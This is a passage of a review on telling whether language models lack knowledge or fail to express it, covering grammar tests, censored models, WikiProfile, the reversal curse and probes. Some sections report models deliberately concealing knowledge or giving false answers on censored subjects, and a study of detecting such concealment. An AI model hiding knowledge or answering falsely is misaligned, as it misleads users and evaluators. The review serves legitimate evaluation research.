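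In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that the new test was easier because Hu et al. had asked which of two sentences was better, while they had asked for a verdict on one sentence. They argued that if probability measures grammaticality, some cutoff should separate good sentences from bad. The best cutoff they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, about the same as in the original study. They also objected to how Hu et al. had graded the prompted replies. One reply was counted as correct although the model had written a sentence about meeting John and Karen before giving the right letter.

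A single cutoff fails for a reason that has little to do with grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether its form is grammatical. A simplified version is:

log P(sentence) = log P(message) + log P(wording | message)

The table shows the effect with invented probabilities.

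| Sentence | Grammatical? | Log probability (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep. | Yes | −9 |
| The dog are asleep. | No | −12 |
| The coin collector is asleep. | Yes | −14 |
| The coin collector are asleep. | No | −17 |

In both pairs the correct sentence is a thousand times more probable than the faulty one, so the model has learned the rule. But no probability cutoff can separate the correct sentences from the faulty ones, because the faulty sentence about the dog is more probable than the correct one about the coin collector. Comparing two versions of the same message cancels the first term.

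The pair test therefore refutes the claim that these models were insensitive to grammatical violations. The narrower claim that davinci-002 and davinci-003 could not reliably tell a user whether a sentence was correct still stands, because they failed at that under both wordings of the question. The narrower claim matters more for some purposes, such as choosing a model to proofread essays.

### Why the extra task hurts small models most

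Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they do not understand the question or cannot hold enough of it in memory. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such *task demands* affect weaker models more than stronger ones.

One study tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, it compared probabilities with prompted judgements. For two kinds of reasoning problem, it compared choosing among fixed answers with writing an answer freely. Scores were generally lower with the more demanding methods, prompted judgements and free writing, but the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for every task except one of the reasoning tests.

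The Pythia and OLMo model families were exceptions in grammar, where the gap hardly changed with size because all of their models scored close to chance when prompted. Hu and Frank used only one wording for each prompted task, so a better prompt might have helped some models.

Hu and Frank found the same pattern during the training of a single model, OLMo 7B, which they tested at ten points. The probability it gave to the correct last word of a passage levelled off early, while the probability it gave to the same word in reply to a question kept rising. An evaluator who relied on questions would have dated the ability later than one who measured the word's probability in the passage.

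Failing a chat question is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge when the model is small or lightly trained. This matters if an evaluator tests small models to save compute and uses the results to estimate what knowledge larger models have.

### The pattern reverses in some newer models

These results describe models from 2024 or earlier. Tests from autumn 2026 show that probabilities no longer always indicate more knowledge than chat questions do, particularly for large models with chat training.

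White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested 67 patterns of English grammar with common, rare and very rare words. They scored each minimal pair by comparing the probabilities of the bare sentences and, separately, by asking the model whether each sentence was acceptable. A model passed the question if it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the good sentence than for the bad one, so a general tendency to say yes did not count against it. The table gives average accuracy for some of their models, where guessing gives 50%.

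| Model | Training | Sentence probability | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Chat | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Chat | 75.2% | 87.2% |

The two small base models still scored higher by probability, but the three large ones scored higher when asked the question. Chat training changed Gemma 4 31B the most. Its score by probability fell by more than 18 points, while its score on the question rose by 7. An evaluator who used only probabilities would have concluded that chat training destroyed much of the model's knowledge of grammar. White and Arase suggest that the probability a chat model assigns to a bare sentence partly reflects the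 model's preference for conversational format. The other two chat models show no comparable fall, so chat training does not always cause one.

The format also changed the answer to White and Arase's main question, whether grammatical knowledge weakens for rare words. One pattern tests which verbs can appear without an object. On this pattern, the average accuracy of six base models was lower for very rare words than for common ones, by 1.6 points when measured by probability and by 14.4 points when measured by the question. Accuracy measured by probability had less room to fall, since it started at 67%, compared with 87% for the question.

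In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found a second way probabilities can hide knowledge. The test was about emphasis. If someone asks who won the race, "ANNA won the race" is a natural reply and "Anna won the RACE" is not. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold type, and tested 17 chat models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

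Every model did better than chance when scored by probability, and small models did much worse when prompted. Some larger models, however, scored highest when shown both sentences and asked for the better one. Gemma 4 31B reached 95% with one wording of this question and 92% with another, both well above its score by probability. Asking about one sentence at a time worked less well.

Pasternak's explanation is that chat models rarely write emphasis that nobody has asked for, so both sentences in a pair are improbable and the difference between their probabilities is a less reliable signal. When the question includes both sentences, how likely the model is to write them no longer matters. To test this, Pasternak replaced capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols, which a model should be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell under both methods, but it fell less when the model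 was asked to choose between the two sentences. Asking the model to choose significantly beat comparing probabilities in twelve cases, up from five.

A low probability can therefore mean that a model has not learned something, or that it has learned not to write that kind of text. In grammar, the second case is a side effect of training. Developers can also cause it deliberately by training a model not to state certain facts.

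### Facts that censored models leave out

The Chinese models described earlier, which sometimes give true answers on censored subjects but often give false ones, allow chat to be compared directly with other formats. Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive subjects, and Qwen3 32B answered all 960 five times in ordinary chat. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, including some from every subject. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90.

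To list the facts that a truthful answer might include, they had GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects, answer each question 20 times. They extracted the individual facts, kept those that appeared in at least three answers, and had another model check them. This produced more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. Each censored model then answered every question ten times, and a grading model recorded which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted.

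Ordinary chat missed many facts that other methods brought out. The most reliable improvements came from three kinds of method:

- *Raw completion* dropped the chat template and had the model continue a plain document.
- *Few-shot prompting* placed earlier questions with truthful answers, on unrelated subjects, before the test question.
- *Honesty training* trained the model further on examples of honest behaviour, also on unrelated subjects.

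The largest change the researchers report came from honesty training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of their two main models. They pooled the ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The model recovered 26% of the facts in ordinary chat and 73% after honesty training. An evaluator who measured the model's knowledge by its ordinary chat answers would have missed nearly two-thirds of the facts it recovered after training.

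The examples and training material are unlikely to have supplied the facts, because they did not cover the censored subjects. The methods also tended to work better when the censored models wrote this material themselves, so the facts probably did not come from an uncensored model.

It is less clear why the methods worked. Few-shot prompting helped even when the earlier exchanges were ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness, and further training on general instructions helped too, so some of the gain may come from disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. Raw completion also changed more than the template. The researchers worded the document to invite a factual answer, and the continuations were longer than ordinary replies, which left room for more facts. Some continuations also contained falsehoods, presented as what a censored model would say.

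Raw completion and few-shot prompting also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. In ordinary chat, all three scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. Both methods raised these scores considerably and reduced falsehoods and refusals.

No method removed all the false answers from any model. The results also don't show that the smaller Qwen3 model lacks the remaining 27% of the facts. It may never have learned some of them and may still suppress others. It may also have left some out because the questions were open and each had many possible answers. Choosing questions that Qwen3 32B had answered badly in chat probably also widened the gap between formats.

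Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the model sometimes answered falsely and sometimes truthfully over questions that it always refused. Constant refusals are common in safety testing, and the researchers expected a method aimed specifically at refusals to overcome most of them.

### When raw completion is the worse test

A base model writes a likely continuation of a text, which is not always a true one. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that even good textbooks contain wrong answers, followed by an explanation of the mistake. A base model that continues a quiz question with a wrong answer may be about to write such an explanation. An evaluator who stops reading after the first word can mistake the answer for ignorance. The model may also drift from the question, for example by turning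 its answer into part of another quiz question.

The text before the blank also suggests what kind of author is writing. After an encyclopedia's description of Australia, "Canberra" is the likely name for the capital. In a story about a pupil who failed geography, "Sydney" may be more likely, even if the model has learned the right answer. This is one reason to test whether a model has encoded a fact by using text that resembles the fact's source, as Calderon and colleagues do.

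Chan and colleagues tested whether correct continuations show reasoning. One kind of prompt stated that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, and that Ann had lunch. It follows that Sam made dinner. The other kind stated the same rule and that Sam made dinner, which leaves open whether Ann had lunch. The researchers wrote 7,600 prompts of each kind and gave them to 13 base models with up to 32 billion parameters.

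Most of the models usually completed both kinds of prompt the same way, by naming the person the second statement had left out and repeating what the first had said about that person. The resulting conclusion is valid for the first kind and invalid for the second. A test that used only the first kind would have suggested that the models used logic, which they may not have done.

Chan and colleagues therefore recommend testing reasoning in chat-trained models, because developers train those models to answer correctly. They accept that the distinction between base and chat-trained models is blurred, since developers now often train base models on questions with correct answers too. Their argument is also weaker for simple facts than for logic, because a model can complete a syllogism by copying names from the prompt but can't produce "Canberra" that way unless the prompt contains it.

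When an evaluator runs raw completion on a base model to judge the chat model made from it, the test also misses any skills that the later training added. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat versions of models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. They gave each model 20 attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, chat training raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29% to 67%.

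The base versions often scored higher elsewhere. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the chat version of Llama 3 70B scored about 33 points below its base version when the prompt contained no worked examples. With eight, it scored 91.5%, close to the base version's 95.4%, so it could evidently still do the arithmetic.

| Test of Llama 3 70B on GSM8K | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
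| No worked examples | 90.8% | About 58% |
| Eight worked examples | 95.4% | 91.5% |

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of chat training, because Munjal and colleagues sampled the two kinds of model differently. For the base models, they started each attempt with a different likely first token, which forces some variety, and then always chose the most probable next token. They sampled all the chat models' attempts at random, so those attempts may have repeated more often.

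Without worked examples on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the base version of Kimi K2 beat its chat version by 6 points, but the chat version of DeepSeek V3.1 beat its base version by 3. The largest reported leads for base models come from two 3-billion-parameter models whose scores are identical in six of seven categories. This looks like a copying error, so those leads are best ignored.

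Even the choice of grading program affected the comparison. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B was 10.8 points ahead of the chat version with one program and 0.8 points ahead with another. The programs differed mainly in how they handled the formatting of answers.

These comparisons are a reason to test both the base and chat versions, where the base model is available, before concluding that a model lacks some knowledge. The base version may fail only because the prompt made a wrong answer likely, and the chat version may fail only because it needed examples or had learned to withhold the answer.

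### Can an outsider tell withholding from ignorance?

Outsiders often see only a commercial model's text output, so they cannot use most of these methods. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting users request the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Without such access, evaluators have to judge from the text alone whether a model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

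*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether hiding knowledge leaves traces in a model's other writing. The researchers made models conceal what they knew about one of five harmless subjects, such as athletes or cities, either by instructing them to or by training them further. They then had both the concealing models and the unmodified originals write short stories on unrelated themes, and trained a classifier to tell the stories apart, which guessing would do correctly half the time.

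For models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was right about 98% of the time when the concealment came from training, but only about 63% of the time when it came from an instruction. The classifier detected concealment from training even when it had learned only from other models hiding other subjects, which is closer to a real audit. Under the same conditions, it missed most cases of instructed concealment. It did better on these when it had learned from stories by the model under suspicion, but its accuracy never exceeded 73%.

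The classifier could not detect instructed concealment in larger models. The researchers tested Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and made the task easier by training the classifier on stories from the same model it would be tested on. It still did no better than chance and labeled every story the same way. A larger classifier did not help. Detection also got worse with size across a series of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

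Training-based concealment remained detectable in all the Qwen3 models, but Ashok and colleagues do not report testing it in models larger than 32 billion parameters. The high detection rates may also depend on crude training, which made the models less fluent and more repetitive. The classifier could have picked up on this damage. A developer training a commercial model to avoid a subject would try to prevent such damage, so the 98% may not carry over to such a model.

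People did not do much better. Ten computer science students, who had first seen labelled examples, were right 64% of the time when the model had been instructed to conceal knowledge and 70% when it had been trained to. They agreed so little that one person's verdict on one story would be almost no use.

Many evaluators already know which subject they are worried about, so their task is easier than detecting concealment from unrelated stories. They can ask about the subject repeatedly, and a single correct answer among many wrong ones is evidence that the model is withholding knowledge, provided that a lucky guess is unlikely. The Qwen3 models' answers on censored subjects provided this kind of evidence. If a model always refuses or always gives the same false answer, its chat replies alone may be compatible with either withholding or a lack of knowledge.

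## Is a wrong answer a missing fact or a failure to recall it?

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the fact and isn't withholding it. For example, one model can link Oasis to the Boardwalk club but not the club to Oasis. An ordinary accuracy score counts this failure the same as a fact the model never learned. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to separate the two.

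### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. One is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test encoding. The first gives the model the article up to the word "bassist" and lets it continue, and the second gives nearly the same text and then asks for the bassist's name.

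Four more questions omit the article. Two *direct* questions ask for the bassist, one worded much like the article and one worded conversationally. Two *reverse* questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times without reasoning first and eight times after reasoning, which produced more than four million answers. A grading model marked them.

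A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding question, but as known only if it passes all four ordinary questions. Reproducing a fact once shows that the model stored it, but a model with reliable access to the fact should be able to answer in either direction and either wording. Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding without reasoning, so that models had less chance to work out the answer from other facts.

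The two rules, applied with and without reasoning, sort facts into five profiles. The table uses Oasis as an example and gives the share of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Answers all four questions at once | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with reasoning | Completes the article, but needs to reason before it can answer all four | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
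| Recall failure | Completes the article, but fails at least one question even with reasoning | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the article, but reasons its way to the answers, perhaps from knowing that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there played the Boardwalk | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Cannot complete the article or answer all four questions | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |

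### What the models stored and what they recalled

GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98.1%. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8%. With reasoning, these failures fell to 12.2% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Much of the gap comes from the strict rule for knowing a fact, which requires a model to pass all four questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would find that GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts, about half the rate under the full rule. That is still a substantial share, because the direct questions ask for the same answer as the encoding questions and differ mainly in leaving out the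 article.

Size made a large difference in the Gemma 3 family, Google's smaller models with downloadable weights.

| Gemma 3 model | Facts encoded | Facts encoded and directly recalled | Encoded facts directly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models stored more facts but were not necessarily better at recalling them. They base this on recall failures as a share of all facts, which rose with size and then levelled off. But a model that stores few facts has few it can fail to recall, so this share can be low even if its recall is poor. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows that larger Gemma models recalled a much larger share of the facts they had stored.

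Whether a wrong answer reflects a missing fact or a failure to recall it therefore depends on the model. Among the facts that Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, did not know even with reasoning, only 13% were encoded, so by this measure most of its failures are missing facts. The share was 58% for Gemma 3 27B, 75% for GPT-5 and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, which by the same measure mostly fails to recall facts it has encoded.

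Models had much more trouble recalling rare facts than encoding them. Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. For the strongest models, a failure to encode rare facts therefore explains only a small part of the gap in scores between popular and rare facts, although earlier researchers had often taken poor scores on rare facts as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store them.

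Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing two wordings of the questions, across all models, with and without reasoning, and found no significant difference in success rates after correcting for the number of tests. This suggests that the recall failures do not come from one awkward style of question. But the tests covered only two styles of wording, and because they compared overall success rates, they could miss cases where the two wordings brought out different facts in equal numbers.

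### The reversal curse changes with the format

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported the difficulty with reverse questions as a failure to learn. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training data had 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, each in 30 wordings. For facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained order and never in reverse.

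For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues also checked the probabilities that the models assigned to names. Given the description, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one from the training set. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help. The researchers noted that their negative result is hard to prove rigorously, because the models might still show the ability in some untested setting.

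"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Chat training might have taught GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, so the researchers also tested Llama base models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

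Multiple choice gave a different result. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on the same invented celebrities and tested each model in both formats. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B. Guessing would score 25% in multiple choice.

| Order in training | What the question gives | Open answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
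| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

In the second row, an evaluator using open answers would conclude that the model had not learned who fits the description, and one using multiple choice would conclude that it had. In the last row these conclusions are reversed, because the model could name the person unaided but did little better than guessing when given four names to choose from.

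Lin and colleagues explain both results by the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name. A model that has learned name-first facts can take each name among the options and recall that person's description, but starting from a name doesn't help a model that has learned description-first facts. One model attached Uriah Hawthorne's description to another person on the list and then chose that person.

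Calderon and colleagues found that question format also changes the conclusion for real facts and much stronger models. When the models had to produce the answer, 12 of the 13 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

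The multiple-choice results don't support so strong a conclusion. When one of the options is Oasis, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether that matches the question. This turns the reverse question back into a direct one, which the model can answer correctly without any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

Training experiments suggest that this link can really be missing. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained in the ordinary way on one order of a fact scored close to 0% on the other, even after seeing many other facts in both orders. Models reversed facts correctly when training also made them predict the first-named item from the second, but accuracy returned to zero when the researchers removed that part of the training. Even in the models that succeeded, the activations for the two directions looked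 like separate entries rather than one shared fact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found almost equal accuracy in both directions once a model had seen both orders in training.

A failed reverse question can therefore mean that the model stored the fact in only one direction, in which case the fact is partly missing, not just hard to recall. The stored direction matters more for a claim that the model lacks the fact, because anyone who can list the plausible answers can ask about each in turn. For example, someone who wants to know which band gave its first concert at the Boardwalk could ask the model where each Manchester band of the period gave its first concert.

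Newer models still answer more accurately when a question names its subject. *ShadowBench* (2026) compared questions that name their subject with questions that hide the name. On little-known subjects from entertainment, hiding the name lowered accuracy by 20.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the drop may come from the extra step of working out who or what the question is about.

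### How reasoning brings facts back

When models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

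The size of this effect is surprising because the questions require no calculation or chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, making one of the eight more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored.

Greater variety cannot be the main reason, because the models trained to reason also became more consistently correct. The Gemma models, which were only told to think step by step, more often produced at least one right answer but became less consistent.

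It is harder to rule out that models infer the answers. Reasoning recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that models had not encoded, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve stored answers. But a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The comparison also rests on few cases for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed to encode only about 40 facts.

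In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning might help models answer factual questions. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and two sets of 1,000 mostly simple questions. They drew up to 100 answers per question and found that reasoning produced correct answers that the models rarely reached without it, even with repeated sampling. Questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

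The first proposed mechanism is extra computation. A model performs calculations for every token it reads or writes, so a longer text before the answer gives it more chances to find the fact. The researchers tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. Beyond a certain length, more repetition stopped helping or made answers worse.

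The second mechanism is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement identifying the tenth king, switched reasoning off and gave the model the remaining facts. It again answered Birendra, but it named the seventh king when given meaningless text of similar length instead.

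On both question sets, lists of recalled facts worked considerably better than filler of similar length. The model wrote these facts itself, and the researchers filtered out statements that gave away the answer, so the lists don't count as information injection in the usual sense.

Priming can also mislead a model, because the facts it recalls may be false. On the first question set, reasoning texts whose facts were all correct led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for those with at least one false fact. Some of this difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

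In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that further training can improve this reasoning. The 11% to 12% of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall with reasoning may therefore include some that the models have stored and could recall with better elicitation.

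### Could the test have supplied the answer?

The claim that the strongest models store nearly all the facts depends on the encoding questions, which typically show a model about 100 words of the article. If a model can make a good guess from those words, the test overstates what it has stored.

Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which built the benchmark, to reject cases such as "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", where anyone can add "South Africa" without knowing the airline. Later checks kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers. But these checks relied on a model's judgement of what another model could guess.

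Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on only 14% of the facts, so the articles do not simply give the answers away. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 50% to 99% correct, which would be unlikely if they were choosing at random among several plausible answers. But a strong model could make the same good guess every time. For example, one WikiProfile question asks which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024, and a model might guess the American Museum of Natural History, the correct answer, from its fame alone. A more direct check would use articles about events after a model's training ended, because any success there must come from guessing or inference.

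In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. When the answer was at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The cue might have helped the model retrieve a stored fact, or it might have made the answer easy to guess, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P can guess Paris.

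To separate these explanations, Sok and colleagues tested four models with the right first token and with a wrong one. The wrong token suited the same kind of answer, and the model had given it about the same probability as the right one. The models followed both cues at similar rates, but they continued the right one more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence of some stored knowledge, but too weak to show that every corrected error was a failure of recall.

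Multiple choice can also overstate what a model knows on reverse questions. For the question about Paterson and three former members of Friends Again, the options were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can reject Friends Again from the question's wording alone. Reverse questions may also need extra details to leave only one right answer. One asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi opened at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a model that knows the director can pick the film without knowing where it opened. These clues could partly explain why reverse questions were often easier in multiple choice.

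Grading can make a model seem to have forgotten a fact that it states correctly. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. Its score on open questions, which required an exact match with the reference answer, fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice score on the same facts hardly changed.

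The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the training but not after it. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the reply. When four worked examples were added to the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly again. This problem was less likely to affect Calderon and colleagues' results because their grading model could accept different wordings. That model agreed with a second grading model on 98.2% of a sample.

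### From Wikipedia to specialist knowledge

The 95% to 98% encoding rates may not hold for specialist subjects, because they were measured on facts from Wikipedia. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training, and other websites repeat much of what it contains. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from the opening paragraphs of articles, and each has one short, unambiguous answer. A model may be much less likely to encode a detail that appears once in a technical paper.

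*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also found that the strongest models rarely fail completely on obscure facts. It asked 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which documented accounts differ. The three strongest models failed to give any verified answer in 2.2% to 2.7% of cases, but models often left out some of the accounts. Among models with downloadable weights and more than a trillion parameters, the best gave the complete set 52% of the time. As in WikiProfile, whether a model appears to lack the knowledge depends on whether one correct answer is enough. These facts have published accounts that a model could have read, and the benchmark does not test whether a model can carry out specialist work.

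A wrong answer on a specialist subject is harder to attribute to either cause. The fact is more likely to be missing than a Wikipedia fact would be, but if the model did store it, the results for rare facts suggest that it would also be harder to recall. To judge how strongly a wrong answer indicates a missing fact, an evaluator would need recall rates for similar material. Calderon and colleagues designed their automated method so that others could apply it to specialist texts, and they estimate that testing a leading model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500. The method needs only the model's answers, not the activations that probes search for stored facts, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

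## If a probe finds the answer inside a model, does the model know it?

WikiProfile can only detect a fact that a model states in at least one context. A probe uses the model's activations instead, so it might detect facts that the model never states. But a probe has to be trained, and its success may come from that training or from a clue that has little to do with the fact.

### How a linear probe works

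While a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token, often thousands of numbers long. To train a probe for truth, a researcher uses the activations of statements labelled true or false, usually those at one layer for each statement's last token. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

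probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until true statements tend to score high and false ones low, while the model stays unchanged. Researchers usually train one probe per layer, keep the one that works best on a separate set of statements, and test it on statements not used for training or selection.

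The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far a statement's activations lie along it. Training finds the direction that best separates the two groups. If most of the true statements were about famous cities, the probe might learn to detect famous cities rather than truth.

### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models store more facts than they express. They needed a measure that would work equally well for a probe and for a model's output, so they defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

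K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

Any method of scoring answers gives a value of K, which is 1 if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. *External* scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while *internal* scores can also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be chance.

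The researchers tried three external scores. The first was the probability of the model writing the answer, and the second was that probability corrected for length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of the reply "correct".

In their worked example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

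| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Corrected for length | Model's judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
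| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and K is the share in which the correct answer scores higher. By answer probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", but "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Correcting for length moves "BMW Group" just ahead of "Volvo" and lowers K to 2/8. When the model judges each answer, "Volvo Buses" outscores three wrong answers and "Volvo" outscores two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

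A probe can get a perfect K without being confident. This one gave "Volvo" a score of only 0.08, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it would have rejected all six answers. The example is also weak evidence that the model knows who makes the bus. Both correct answers repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a rule that preferred answers with a repeated word would also have scored 8/8.

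### What the probe found in three models

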